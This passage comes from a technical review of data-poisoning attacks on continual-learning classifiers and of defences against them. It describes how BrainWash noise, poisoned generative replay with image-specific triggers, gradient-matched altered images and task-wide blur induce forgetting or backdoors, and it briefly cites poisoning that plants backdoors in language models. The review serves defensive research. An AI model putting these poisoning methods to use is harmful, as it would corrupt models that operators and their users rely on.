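Raising λ, the strength of the EWC penalty, keeps any single task from moving the weights very far, but it was a poor defense against this attack in tests by Abbasi and colleagues. They trained models on the first nine CIFAR-100 tasks at various fixed values of λ and then poisoned the tenth. The attack increased forgetting at every value, including the best one for clean data. Higher values reduced the damage slightly but made the model considerably worse overall.

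The preprint covered only regularisation-based methods. For the CVPR version, Abbasi and colleagues added two replay methods with a buffer of 1,000 old images, again on ten-task CIFAR-100. Experience replay (ER) is the standard method. ER-ACE computes the error on old and new images separately to keep the new classes from interfering with the old ones. These tests used the reckless attacker and the larger noise. Accuracy again refers to the last task.

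| | ER BWT | ER accuracy | ER-ACE BWT | ER-ACE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | −18.9 | 71.2 | −9.8 | 80.1 |
| Attack using reconstructed images | −23.1 | 53.8 | −16.6 | 55.1 |
| Attack using the buffer's images | −27.7 | 49.5 | −17.0 | 55.9 |

The attack added 4 to 7 points of forgetting when the attacker could not read the buffer, compared with 24 under EWC. The difference isn't fair evidence that replay helps, because the replay models had to choose among all the classes seen so far, whereas the EWC models had separate outputs for each task. Reading the buffer made the attack on ER noticeably stronger but hardly changed the attack on ER-ACE. In every case, accuracy on the new task fell by at least 17 points, so an operator with a clean validation set and a reasonable idea of what accuracy to expect would have had a warning.

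### Reconstructed images as test data

If an attacker can rebuild usable examples of a deleted task, the operator might be able to do the same and test the model on them. No published work appears to have tried using this to check a continual learner for poisoned updates, so the case for it is inferred from BrainWash and related fields.

The procedure would have to start from a copy of the model saved before the suspect update. Images reconstructed from the current model are, by construction, ones it classifies correctly, so they can't show what it has lost. Operators who keep earlier copies for rollback could, in principle, produce test images long after deleting the real ones, then compare how the saved and updated models classify them.

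BrainWash provides some indirect support. Its noise raises the model's error on reconstructed images, and the error on real images rises with it. An operator also needs damage to real performance to show up on the reconstructed images, and needs harmless updates not to set off the alarm. Abbasi and colleagues did not measure either.

The closest working examples come from federated learning, in which many devices train copies of a shared model on their own data and send the results to a central server to be combined. The server never sees the data, so it has to evaluate updates in much the same position as an operator who has deleted everything. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the server uses the sequence of past shared models to build 100 artificial examples, chosen so that training on them reproduces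 the changes from one model to a later one. This technique differs from inversion. The server then measures each device's model on these examples and keeps the largest group with similar errors. With 30% of the devices malicious, the system classified 94% to 100% of the devices correctly under four different attacks on five image datasets. Two other systems, *Robust Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) and *FedFG* (2026), also score updates on generated data.

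These systems have an advantage over a continual learner because the server can compare dozens of updates from the same round, most of them benign, and look for outliers. Dou and colleagues point out that their artificial examples needn't resemble the real data, as long as benign and malicious models behave differently on them. An operator with a single update has no benign ones to compare it with, and would have to know how far the score normally falls after a clean update.

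Research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove chosen data from a trained model, uses inversion more directly. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) assumes that inversion should fail to recover the features of a class that a model has successfully forgotten. An operator could use the same reasoning to check whether a model has retained a class it was supposed to keep. The reconstructed images are hard to judge by eye, and the paper's attack relies instead on the model's predicted probabilities for them.

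There is good reason to doubt that the reconstructed images resemble the original data. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 27 inversion set-ups, most of them on face recognition models. In one, a second classifier trained on the same people accepted 91% of the reconstructed faces as the right person, but a general-purpose model that compared them with real photographs accepted only 28%. Separate classifiers took between 74% and 98% of the failed reconstructions for the target person, compared with under 1% of ordinary photographs of somebody else. The failed reconstructions evidently contain patterns that classifiers respond to and people don't recognise. A model could keep responding to those patterns after losing the ability to recognise real faces, or stop responding to them after a harmless update.

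Better reconstructions are possible. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning*, use inversion to produce images for replay, and find that a class label alone leaves too much undetermined. So they record, while the real data still exist, how the network's internal features are distributed for each class, and then reconstruct images that match. They also warn that replaying poor reconstructions can cause forgetting, which makes later reconstructions worse. Using the images only for testing avoids this problem, because the model never trains on them. Reconstruction still takes a lot of computation for large models, since every small change to an image requires a pass back through the whole network.

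Privacy limits how good the images can usefully be. An operator who was legally required to delete medical scans or faces could hardly store convincing reconstructions of them. For everyday classes such as ships and cats, a public image generator might be a simpler source. *Federated Learning Client Pruning for Noisy Labels* (2024) uses a server's validation set to exclude devices with badly labelled data. Replacing the real validation images with pictures from Stable Diffusion changed the method's results by at most 0.65 percentage points. A public generator wouldn't help with a factory's own parts or a hospital's scans, which may not have been in its training data.

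Inputs that don't resemble the old data can also be used to detect tampering. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) constructs inputs for which a model's outputs shift when its weights change even slightly, and detects tampering more than 99% of the time with fewer than ten queries. This works for a model that is supposed to stay the same, but a continual learner's weights change with every legitimate task, so the method would report tampering each time.

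Testing reconstructed images directly would take fairly little extra work, since BrainWash already produces them along with both poisoned and clean updates. Researchers would measure each updated model on the reconstructed images and on the real ones, then see whether the first score predicts the second. They would also need to test an attacker who expects this check and designs noise that lowers performance on real images but not on reconstructed ones.

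## Damage that appears only after the data are gone

Operators who use generative replay already train their models on artificial examples of old tasks. Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023), in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, found a way to corrupt the source of those examples. BrainWash and the attack by Han and colleagues make a model forget old tasks while it learns the poisoned one. Under Kang, Shi and Zhang's attack, the model learns the poisoned task well and forgets it only when it learns the next one, after the operator has deleted the poisoned images.

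### The replay loop

In the version of generative replay that Kang and colleagues attack, the operator repeats four steps for each task:

1. Train the classifier on the task's real images, mixed with generated images of earlier tasks.
2. Train a generator, the model that will later imitate these images, on the same real images and their labels.
3. Delete the real images.
4. When the next task arrives, use the generator to produce labelled images of the old one, and return to step 1.

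After step 3, the classifier trains on that task only with the generator's output, so it can pick up any mistake the generator has learned. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017) introduced the modern form of the method in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* and pointed out that a perfect generator would make it equivalent to joint training. They came close with handwritten digits, where accuracy slipped from 98.8% to 98.6% over five classifiers trained in a row, each after the first learning only from its predecessor's generated images. They saw larger losses with photographs of house numbers, and warned that the method depends heavily on the quality of the generator.

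Generative replay can also fail without an attacker. Zverev, Koepke and Henriques (2025), in *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond*, trained generators on photographs of flowers and then retrained them repeatedly on their own output. The labels became unreliable faster than the images did. Within a few rounds, a classifier trained on the output did little better than chance on real flowers. The test was deliberately harsh, with no real data in the later rounds. Kang and colleagues use a separate generator for each task, which avoids training generators on generated images, but each generator still learns any errors in the real images it is trained on.

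### How the attack delays the damage

The attacker can alter part of the current task's data but can't see the victim's weights, the replayed images or any future task. The attacker trains their own classifier and generator as stand-ins to design the poison. An outside supplier of images could plausibly carry out this attack, but the two earlier attacks are less plausible for such a supplier.

In the strongest version, the attacker gives 25% of the images a wrong label and adds a faint pattern to each, changing at most 5% of its pixels. A separate network generates a different pattern to fit each image, a technique that Nguyen and Tran introduced in 2020. Another 15% of the images keep their correct labels but carry a pattern made for some other image, which teaches the classifier to ignore a pattern unless it matches the image. The remaining 60% are clean.

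When the task is to tell 0 from 1, the classifier learns to label a 0 correctly unless the image carries the pattern matched to 0, in which case it answers "1". Ordinary test images have no pattern, so the classifier gets nearly all of them right.

The generator learns from the same images but reproduces them only approximately, keeping the broad shapes and the wrong labels and losing most of the faint patterns. When the operator later uses it to produce images labelled "1", some look like a 0, and nothing marks them as exceptions. The classifier trains on them and starts to misclassify ordinary zeros.

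The attacker needs the pattern to hide the damage. In a control experiment, Kang and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels and left the images alone. From the second task on, accuracy on the current task fell below 20%, compared with nearly 100% without an attack, so an operator would have noticed immediately. Kang and colleagues don't explain why accuracy fell so far when three-quarters of the labels were still correct.

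### Fixed and input-dependent patterns

A fixed pattern would not work, because the generator reproduces it. Kang and colleagues compared their input-dependent patterns with a white square in the top left corner, varying the share of training images that carried each. The square appeared in nearly the same share of generated images as of training images. When 90% of training images carried an input-dependent pattern, only about 40% of generated images did. These figures come from a detector that was 97% accurate, though it may have missed patterns that the generator had distorted.

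In a second test, without using the detector, Kang and colleagues trained a new classifier on generated images and tested it on images carrying the patterns. The white square still caused an error every time, but the input-dependent patterns never did.

The pattern has to depend on the image in a way too complicated for the generator to reproduce. A generator easily reproduced squares, triangles and circles in random colours and positions, so varying the pattern at random isn't enough.

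The second test also raises a doubt about the explanation. Kang and colleagues describe their measure as the proportion of misclassified images, so a result of zero would mean that the new classifier recognised every digit correctly, even though it learned from a generator trained with 25% wrong labels. Wrong labels in the replay may therefore do little harm until the classifier also has to learn a new task. None of the experiments separates the effect of the wrong labels from the effect of learning a new task.

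### How much the model forgot

The most complete figures are for models that learned to classify ten kinds of clothing and then ten digits, with the same ten labels for both. Accuracy on clothing was about 93% after the first task, even with the poison. After the models learned the digits, it fell to 14% with no replay, 66% with clean replay and 17% with poisoned replay, where guessing would give 10%. Of the 76 points lost under attack, about 27 would have been lost with clean replay too, and the poison accounts for the other 49.

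On split MNIST, a sequence of five digit pairs, clean replay kept accuracy high on every pair. The table shows the results for different amounts of poison. Accuracy on the current task stayed high under the attack, and was nearly 100% with the largest amount of poison.

| Images with wrong labels | Images with mismatched patterns | Attacker's stand-in classifier | Accuracy on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
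| 25% | 15% | Similar to the victim's | About 25% |
| 15% | 10% | Similar to the victim's | About 30% |
| 5% | 5% | Similar to the victim's | Above 70% |
| 5% | 5% | Different design | About 35% |

Oddly, in the last two rows, the attacker who knew less about the victim did much more damage. This may be partly because the last experiment had a weaker starting point, with 90% accuracy under clean replay. Accuracy also fluctuated during training. It is therefore hard to say how little poison would be enough.

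On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced accuracy on earlier tasks to zero but left accuracy on the current task as high as it was without the attack. Even replay of clean data had only partly protected the earlier tasks. Results were broadly similar on two other datasets, permuted digits and a mix of handwritten letters and digits. All five datasets use very small images, and the longest sequence had ten tasks.

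### Detecting, tracing and repairing the loss

Kang and colleagues poisoned every task in turn, but the operator's problem is easier to see with only one poisoned task. Suppose a supplier poisons the third task, telling 4 from 5. The operator tests the classifier on clean images, sees nearly 100% accuracy, and deletes the data. An honest supplier then provides the fourth task, telling 6 from 7. After the classifier learns it, accuracy on 4 and 5 drops to 25%.

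To detect the loss, the operator needs real, correctly labelled examples of 4 and 5. Generated ones are a poor substitute because they may have the same wrong labels that the classifier learned, and it would then score well on them. The classifier may also process generated images differently from real ones. In a replay system built on a diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator, Zverev and colleagues could tell real images from generated ones with at least 99.9% accuracy using the classifier's internal features.

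Tracing the cause is harder. The accuracy matrix would show 1.00 for the third task after it was learned and 0.25 after the fourth, which would point to the fourth task's supplier, who is honest. The original images of 4 and 5 would show the mislabelling, but they are gone. A record of who supplied each task helps only if the operator thinks to check the third.

The generator is kept because the loop uses it, and its images are useful evidence. In the paper's examples, a poisoned generator given the label "1" often produced other digits. A classifier trained on clean data flagged 24% of the replayed images as mislabelled. An operator could probably find the bad generator by looking through the output of each one. The operator still wouldn't know whether the cause was an attack, careless labelling or a badly trained generator, because the generator has lost most of the patterns that would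 point to an attack.

A saved copy of the classifier from the end of the third task would still respond to the patterns. However, Neural Cleanse, the standard tool for finding such patterns, searches for a single pattern that works on every image, and each of these patterns works on only one image. Kang and colleagues didn't run the tool themselves and rely on Nguyen and Tran's earlier results for this point.

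Restoring the weights saved before the fourth task recovers a classifier that recognises 4 and 5, but the third task's generator is still poisoned, so training on the fourth task again would cause the same damage. If the operator discards the generator and trains without replay, the model forgets 4 and 5 in the ordinary way, and on split digits its accuracy on them falls to zero. A lasting repair needs correctly labelled examples of 4 and 5, which could come from a small buffer of real images or from the generator after someone has corrected its labels.

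### Checking the labels

Kang and colleagues tested only one defence, a filter that discards a chosen share of the replayed images as outliers. They tried shares of 15%, 25% and 35%. The filter helped slightly on split digits, but accuracy on earlier tasks still fell below 50%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy still fell almost to zero. The filter easily caught clean images with flipped labels, but replayed images were harder to filter, probably because the generator had turned the patterns into noise that made good and bad examples look more alike.

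They did not try the filter on the incoming images. Unlike the attacks in the last two sections, this one uses wrong labels, so a person checking those images could see that a picture of a 0 is labeled as a 1. With 25% of the labels wrong, someone who checked twenty random images would have a 0.3% chance of finding no wrong labels. With 5% wrong, the chance would be 36%, so they would need to check more images. This is easy for digits and clothing, but medical scans, for example, would need an expert.

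Another possible defence is to ignore the generator's labels. In the original design by Shin and colleagues, the generator produces only images, and the previous version of the classifier labels them. Under this attack, that classifier is accurate on images without a pattern, and most generated images have none. It should therefore label a generated 0 as "0" even if similar images were labelled "1" in the poisoned data. Kang and colleagues attack a generator that supplies the labels itself, so much of the damage might disappear under the older design. Some would probably remain, because some generated images keep their pattern and others are blurred mixtures of two digits.

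Nobody appears to have tested this. Umer and Polikar (2021), in *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, attacked a replay system in which the older classifier supplies the labels, but their attacker has to add a pattern to the test images to cause the errors. A more recent system, *DR.WILSS* (2026), which learns to label the regions of an image, compares the model's prediction for each generated image with the labels it is supposed to have. This check is meant to catch bad images from the generator, but it might also catch many of the mislabelled ones here.

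### Stronger generators

The attack works only if the generator loses fine detail. If the generator copied its training images exactly, the patterns would reappear with the wrong labels, and the classifier would keep misclassifying only patterned images. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack would then fail to cause forgetting, though the operator would still have a backdoored model.

They tested two generators, a conditional Wasserstein GAN and a conditional variational autoencoder, both now dated. *When Generative Replay Meets Evolving Deepfakes* (2025), a paper on detecting forged faces, calls the GAN outdated and gets much better results by replaying images from diffusion models. No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tried the attack on a continual learner with a diffusion generator. Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani (2026), in *Amnesia*, cite the attack but leave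 generative replay out of their experiments, which attack buffers of real examples.

Work outside continual learning suggests that a stronger generator may or may not keep the pattern. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) poisoned diffusion models with a fine-grained pattern that varies by image, then trained classifiers on a mixture of real and generated images. The pattern worked on 97.7% of test images when it was placed directly in the classifier's training data, and on 75.0% when it passed through a diffusion model trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. It worked on 2.5% when it passed through a pretrained Stable Diffusion model that had been fine-tuned in the ordinary way on larger photographs. All the labels in these experiments were correct, so generated images that lost the pattern did no harm.

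The forgetting attack works only if the generator also reproduces the wrong labels, which a language model may not do. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) finds that, under the usual attacks, the text a poisoned model generates is mostly clean.

*From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (Pan, Yao and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest evidence on images. The researchers trained diffusion models on images with both patterns and wrong labels. In one setting with a fixed pattern, 54% of the images generated for the attacker's chosen label showed the wrong object with the pattern, and only 0.5% showed the wrong object without it. The forgetting attack needs images of the second kind. The researchers also tried a subtler attack that warps each image slightly. With 5% of the data poisoned, it succeeded 99.8% of the time against a classifier trained on the original images and 3.4% of the time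 against one trained on generated images. Accuracy on clean images was 98.8% for the first classifier and 91.9% for the second, a much smaller loss than Kang and colleagues found. But these classifiers were not trained on a second task, and the forgetting would appear only during that training.

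## Filtering incoming data before training

An operator can also look for poison before training, while the new data are still available. The experiments described so far mostly did not test this. In *PACOL*, Li and Ditzler (2023) tried four standard outlier filters on incoming images that contained two kinds of poison. The filters worked well on the crude kind in simple images, but three of the four did little better on the subtle kind than removing images at random.

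### Two kinds of poison that push the weights the same way

Both kinds of poison are meant to make the model forget one earlier task. In the first, the attacker mislabels images from that task and mixes them into the new task's data. The model unlearns the right answers as it learns the wrong ones. A human reviewer could notice this poison, since an aeroplane looks out of place in a batch of birds and cats. If 1% of the batch is poisoned, a reviewer who checks 300 random images has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned image.

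The second kind contains no old images and no wrong labels. The attacker slightly alters some of the new images so that training on them moves the weights in nearly the same direction as the mislabelled old examples would. Training changes the weights according to the gradient, which gives the slope of the model's error with respect to each weight. The attacker therefore looks for altered images x′ that satisfy

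∇L(x′_new, y_correct) ≈ ∇L(x_old, y_wrong)

The left side is the gradient for altered new images with correct labels, and the right side is the gradient for old images with wrong labels. If the two were equal, one step of ordinary training on either set would change the weights in the same way. In practice they are only roughly equal, because the attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.06 or 0.1 (depending on the experiment) on a scale from black to white. The gradients also change as the model learns, so the attacker matches them at several points in a simulated training run.

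### How each filter picks outliers

Each filter has a budget, the share of incoming data it may remove. Removing 5% of the data at random would catch about 5% of the poison, so a useful filter with that budget has to catch much more.

The norm filter averages the images in each class to find the class's centre, then removes the images furthest from it. It can catch a 0 labelled "1", which is far from the centre of the 1s, but it can miss an altered 0 that keeps its correct label, because that image stays close to the other 0s.

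A one-class support vector machine (SVM) filter fits a boundary around most of the data and removes the points outside it. The boundary can be curved, so the filter can flag an image at an ordinary distance from the centre if few other images lie in that direction.

An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random until each image is alone. Unusual images usually need fewer splits.

The local outlier factor compares the density of images around an image with the density around its nearest neighbours. An image in a sparse area next to a dense cluster counts as an outlier. This filter may miss poisoned images that resemble one another, because they can form their own dense cluster.

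Li and Ditzler ran each filter on raw pixels and on deep features, which are the signals in the second-to-last layer of a model trained on the first task. Deep features let the filter use some of what the model learned from the old task, and an operator can compute them without any old data. They also tried t-SNE, which places similar images close together on a two-dimensional map.

### What the filters caught

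The digit test used only the 0s and 1s from the fifth task of rotated MNIST, in which each task shows the digits at a different angle. The photograph test used the second of five two-class tasks from CIFAR-10. In both tests, 1% of the incoming task was poisoned. The table gives the percentage of poisoned images that each filter removed with a 5% budget.

| Filter and input | Mislabelled digits | Altered digits | Mislabelled photographs | Altered photographs |
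|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm, raw pixels | 98.5 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 3.9 |
| Norm, deep features | 96.4 | 7.9 | 57.6 | 4.5 |
| One-class SVM, raw pixels | 67.1 | 17.9 | 52.5 | 16.9 |
| One-class SVM, deep features | 66.0 | 18.2 | 52.9 | 57.7 |
| Isolation forest, raw pixels | 76.7 | 6.6 | 11.6 | 4.0 |
| Isolation forest, deep features | 81.7 | 6.8 | 59.4 | 2.6 |
| Local outlier factor, raw pixels | 19.2 | 7.5 | 16.3 | 2.0 |
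| Local outlier factor, deep features | 29.8 | 7.6 | 16.5 | 2.9 |

On digits, the norm filter on raw pixels removed nearly all the mislabelled images but only 7.8% of the altered ones, barely more than chance. The best filter for altered digits, the one-class SVM on deep features, caught 18.2%.

Raw pixels were much less useful for photographs, probably because two pictures of the same kind of object can differ as much as pictures of different objects. The norm filter caught 10.3% of the mislabelled photographs when it used raw pixels and 57.6% when it used deep features. The isolation forest caught 59.4% using deep features. Several filters caught fewer altered photographs than random removal would have, so by those measures the altered images looked slightly more typical than the clean ones.

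The one-class SVM on deep features was the exception, catching 57.7% of the altered photographs. An operator could not have known in advance to choose it. The same filter caught 16.9% when applied to raw pixels, and Li and Ditzler describe its success on deep features as surprising. That combination was also the best of twelve pairings of filter and input, and picking the best one after seeing the results makes filtering look more effective than it would be in practice.

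The filter also discards a lot of clean data. In a batch of 10,000 photographs with 100 poisoned ones, it would remove 442 clean photographs and 58 poisoned ones, leaving 42 poisoned photographs in the training data. Li and Ditzler didn't retrain models on the filtered data, so it is unclear how much forgetting those 42 would cause. They also didn't test attacks designed to get past a particular filter.

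Li and Ditzler's *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks* (2022) describes an earlier version of the attack. Its only evidence of stealth was a t-SNE map in which altered digits lay close to clean ones. In the later photograph test, the one-class SVM caught 2.3% of the altered images using a t-SNE map and 57.7% using deep features. Poison that lies close to clean data on a t-SNE map may therefore be fairly easy to find by other means.

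### What stealth costs the attacker

The altered images are harder to catch but do much less damage. Li and Ditzler measured the damage by training models on five tasks in sequence with generative replay and adding poison to the fourth and fifth. The table shows final accuracy on the first task, in per cent, when poison made up 5% of the training data for those two tasks.

| Tasks | Clean data | Altered images | Mislabelled images |
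|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 93.3 | 83.4 | 16.5 |
| Split digits | 87.1 | 65.7 | 4.3 |
| Split house numbers | 71.0 | 59.8 | 14.7 |

On rotated digits, the altered images lowered accuracy by about 10 points and the mislabelled ones by about 77. Even 1% of mislabelled images cut accuracy to 49.6%, a much larger drop than 5% of altered images caused. A filter that reliably removes mislabelled images is worth running even if it misses altered ones, because it forces the attacker to use a much weaker poison. The protection is incomplete, since altered images still lowered accuracy by 21 points on split digits.

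Regularisation-based methods showed the same pattern on rotated digits. With Synaptic Intelligence, accuracy on the first task fell from 54.5% to 42.4% with altered images and to 21.4% with mislabelled ones. These models had already forgotten a lot without poisoning, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

Checking accuracy on the newest task would not have revealed either attack. On rotated digits with generative replay, accuracy on the fifth task was 94.5% with clean data, 96.8% with altered images and 93.6% with mislabelled ones.

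With 5% of the photographs altered, accuracy on the first task fell only from 78.3% to 75.6%. The one-class SVM thus did best on the photographs, where altered images did little harm, and caught fewer than one in five on digits, where they did more. The two sets of experiments aren't directly comparable, however, because the filter tests put 1% poison into a single task. Nobody has measured how well the filters work at the 5% level that caused the worst damage.

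The figures above are for an attacker with the model's weights and the old task's training data. Li and Ditzler also tested weaker attackers, who had only a similar sample of old data and trained a stand-in model on it. On rotated digits, accuracy on the first task was 85.0% when the stand-in had the same design as the victim model and 87.0% when it did not, compared with 83.4% for the strongest attacker. A supplier who has never seen the operator's model could therefore do most of the same damage, provided they can get images similar to those in the old task.

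### Why a new task is hard to screen

A filter needs an estimate of what normal data look like. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) distinguishes a filter that the poison cannot influence from one trained on the data it checks. In a static pipeline, the operator can get closer to the first kind by calculating class centres from older, trusted images. In a continual pipeline, the new task may contain classes the operator has never seen, so the operator has to calculate their centres from the incoming data being checked. If 1% of that data is poisoned, the centres hardly move, but a larger share could shift them.

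Keeping the old centres might not help even when the classes stay the same. In rotated MNIST, a filter that used them could reject valid digits because of their new angle.

The usual advice on telling an attack from ordinary change is unreliable in continual learning, where a legitimate new task is often an abrupt change. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, says that slow changes in a system's data or performance are more likely to be drift, while abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. This rule would raise an alarm at the start of almost every task and might miss an attacker who works gradually.

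Automatic drift detectors don't clearly solve the problem of poisoned incoming data. In *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of models for networks of connected devices, the number of alarms from one detector varied greatly with the type of classifier and the kind and amount of poison. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, found that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against the accompanying drift detectors, so testing the classifier alone is not enough. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, prove that no defence of a regularisation-based learner succeeds if the attacker can poison a fixed share of tasks with unlimited noise or shifts.

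A filter could instead check how each image would affect the model. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a software security non-profit, lists two such methods. One rejects training examples that make the model perform worse, and the other compares the influence of examples during retraining. Either might work better against this attack than the four filters, because the altered images look ordinary but have gradients designed to damage the model's performance on an old task.

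However, the operator needs some old examples to recognise that damage. In a two-class task, training on an old image with the wrong label pushes the weights in the opposite direction from training on it with the right one. An operator with a small store of correctly labelled old images could therefore check whether a new image's gradient opposes theirs. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method makes a similar comparison for whole updates, but nobody appears to have tried it as a filter for these altered images.

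*Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (2024) avoids the detection problem in a different way. Its defence against backdoors leaves the poisoned examples in the training data and tries to make the model classify even those correctly.

### Provenance records

Some audits rely on records of the data's history rather than on how the data look. A provenance record lists where each batch came from, who labelled it and who has changed it since. The NSA and its partners recommend a signed, append-only ledger, where people can add entries but cannot alter existing ones unnoticed. They also recommend storing a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file.

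Hashes can expose a cheap and practical attack on web data. Some public image datasets are lists of web addresses, and some of those addresses belong to domains that have since expired. Anyone who buys the domains can replace the images. According to NSA guidance, effectively poisoning a dataset this way costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. An operator can detect the replacement by comparing each downloaded image's hash with one recorded when the image was listed. This check doesn't detect images that were already poisoned when they were listed.

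Records are useful in a continual pipeline because they can outlast the data. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, a group that sets standards for recording the origin of digital content, describes a record that can point to a dataset file or a chunk of streamed data. That suits a system that receives its data one task at a time. The pointer stops working when the operator deletes the chunk, but the operator can keep a hash of it. If the model starts failing on old tasks months later and the supplier can produce a copy of the batch, the operator can use the hash to confirm that it is the same batch, then search it for poison. This check depends on the supplier's honesty, since a dishonest supplier would presumably claim to have lost the batch.

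The supplier may also have lied from the start. OWASP warns that provenance records are only as good as the claims in them, and that they don't prevent attacks unless someone checks them before training. An altered image from a correctly identified supplier would still have an accurate record. Provenance is therefore more useful for tracing an attack than for preventing one, unless the operator accepts data only from suppliers it has good reason to trust.

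### Limits on each supplier's share

An operator can also limit how much any one supplier contributes. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, recommended capping the number of examples from each user, or giving each report less weight as a user sends more of them. He had counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to corrupt Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate.

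In continual learning, a cap on each supplier's share of the data has to apply within each task. A supplier who provides 5% of all the data over twenty tasks might have provided all the data for one task, in which case the model learns that task with no other supplier's data to dilute any poisoned examples.

Even a strict cap on each supplier's share of the data may be too loose. A supplier limited to 5% of each task could still deliver, over two successive tasks, the amount of mislabelled data that cut accuracy on rotated digits from 93.3% to 16.5%. Some attacks may depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. Anthropic and two British institutes found in October 2025 that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models trained on far more clean text. Those models were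 not continual learners, but the result suggests that even a small percentage of poisoned data may be unsafe.

Having several sources is more useful if the operator compares their data. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) proves that if fewer than half of the sources are corrupt, a learner that keeps the sources separate can approach the lowest possible error as each source supplies more data. This holds no matter how the corrupt sources change their data. Merging the data before applying a robust training procedure does not give the same guarantee. Adding more sources does not necessarily help if each supplies only a little data.

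This kind of comparison needs no old data, because it checks the new task's suppliers against one another. The proof assumes, however, that all honest sources draw from the same distribution. For each task, the operator would need at least three suppliers, no more than one of them dishonest, who collect the same classes of image under much the same conditions. That might be practical for photographs of ships, but it would rarely be possible for a hospital's scans or images of the rooms in one person's house.

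## One fully poisoned task, and detection from changes in the model

Operators cannot compare suppliers when a single supplier provides the whole task. Pawlak and colleagues studied this case in a paper posted in July 2025 and published in a conference volume in 2026. Their attack requires less of the attacker than any other described so far. The attacker controls the training images for one task but never sees the model or the data for any other task. They apply an ordinary image corruption, such as blur, and leave the labels correct, without designing noise or training a stand-in model.

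The attack has two versions. In full corruption, the attacker blurs every image in the task. In half corruption, the attacker blurs every image in only half of the task's classes.

Most of the experiments use small photographs and a small network. CIFAR-10 is split into five tasks of two classes each, and CIFAR-100 into a first task of fifty classes and later tasks of ten. The model stores no old examples and must choose among all the classes it has learned. The test images are never corrupted, and each reported result is an average of five runs.

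### The same corrupted images in joint and continual training

The most direct comparison is between two models, with the third CIFAR-10 task half corrupted. One model trained on all ten classes at once. The other learned the tasks in sequence with learning without forgetting (LwF), which penalises changes in the model's outputs on the new images. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

| | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks | All tasks |
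|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, clean data | 93.4 | 93.6 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Joint training, half corruption | 93.8 | 46.2 | 92.7 | 83.8 |
| LwF, clean data | 62.3 | 50.2 | 63.9 | 60.5 |
| LwF, half corruption | 43.8 | 41.9 | 50.2 | 46.0 |

Under joint training, accuracy fell by 47.4 points on the poisoned task but rose by 0.4 points on the earlier tasks and 0.3 on the later ones, so the harm was limited to the poisoned task. Under continual training, the poisoned task lost only 8.3 points, but accuracy fell by 18.5 points on the earlier tasks and 13.7 on the later ones.

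Pawlak and colleagues attribute the gap to the clean images of other classes that only joint training provides. In the explanation that follows, A is the blurred class and B is the sharp one. In joint training, nine of the ten classes are sharp, so sharpness is almost no help in identifying an image's class. Only A is blurred, so the model learns to answer "A" when an image is blurred. It then rarely recognises A in the test, where every image is sharp, but it still recognises B. Accuracy of nearly 0% on A and a little over 90% on B averages to the 46.2% in the table.

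During the third task, the continual learner sees only blurred images of A and sharp images of B, so it can separate them perfectly by answering "B" whenever an image is sharp. But all the test images from the earlier tasks are sharp too, so it now tends to call them B. The errors fit this explanation, since after the attack the model almost never predicted A and predicted B far too often.

LwF may then preserve the mistake. Before the fourth task, it records the current model's responses to the new images, and it penalises later departures from them. If the model is already biased towards B on sharp images, the penalty helps to maintain that bias.

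### Other evidence that shortcuts spread between tasks

A supplier can cause this kind of damage by accident. Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, trained models on pairs of CIFAR-100 tasks in which half the classes appeared mostly in greyscale and the other half mostly in colour. They varied how strongly colour predicted the class in one task and tested whether the model changed its answers about images from the other task when only the colouring changed. A strong link between colour and class in either task made the model more likely to change its answers in the other.

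Lee and colleagues found that methods favouring plasticity passed more of the bias back to the earlier task, while methods favouring stability passed more of it forward. Pawlak and colleagues found the opposite when they made the LwF penalty ten times stronger on CIFAR-100. The accuracy loss on earlier tasks grew from 3.1 to 7.1 points, and the loss on later tasks shrank from 12.6 to 7.4. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the measurements. A weakly protected model forgets a lot even with clean data, so an attacker has less accuracy to destroy on earlier tasks. A strong penalty may also stop the model from fully learning the shortcut. An operator therefore can't count on a stronger penalty to contain the damage.

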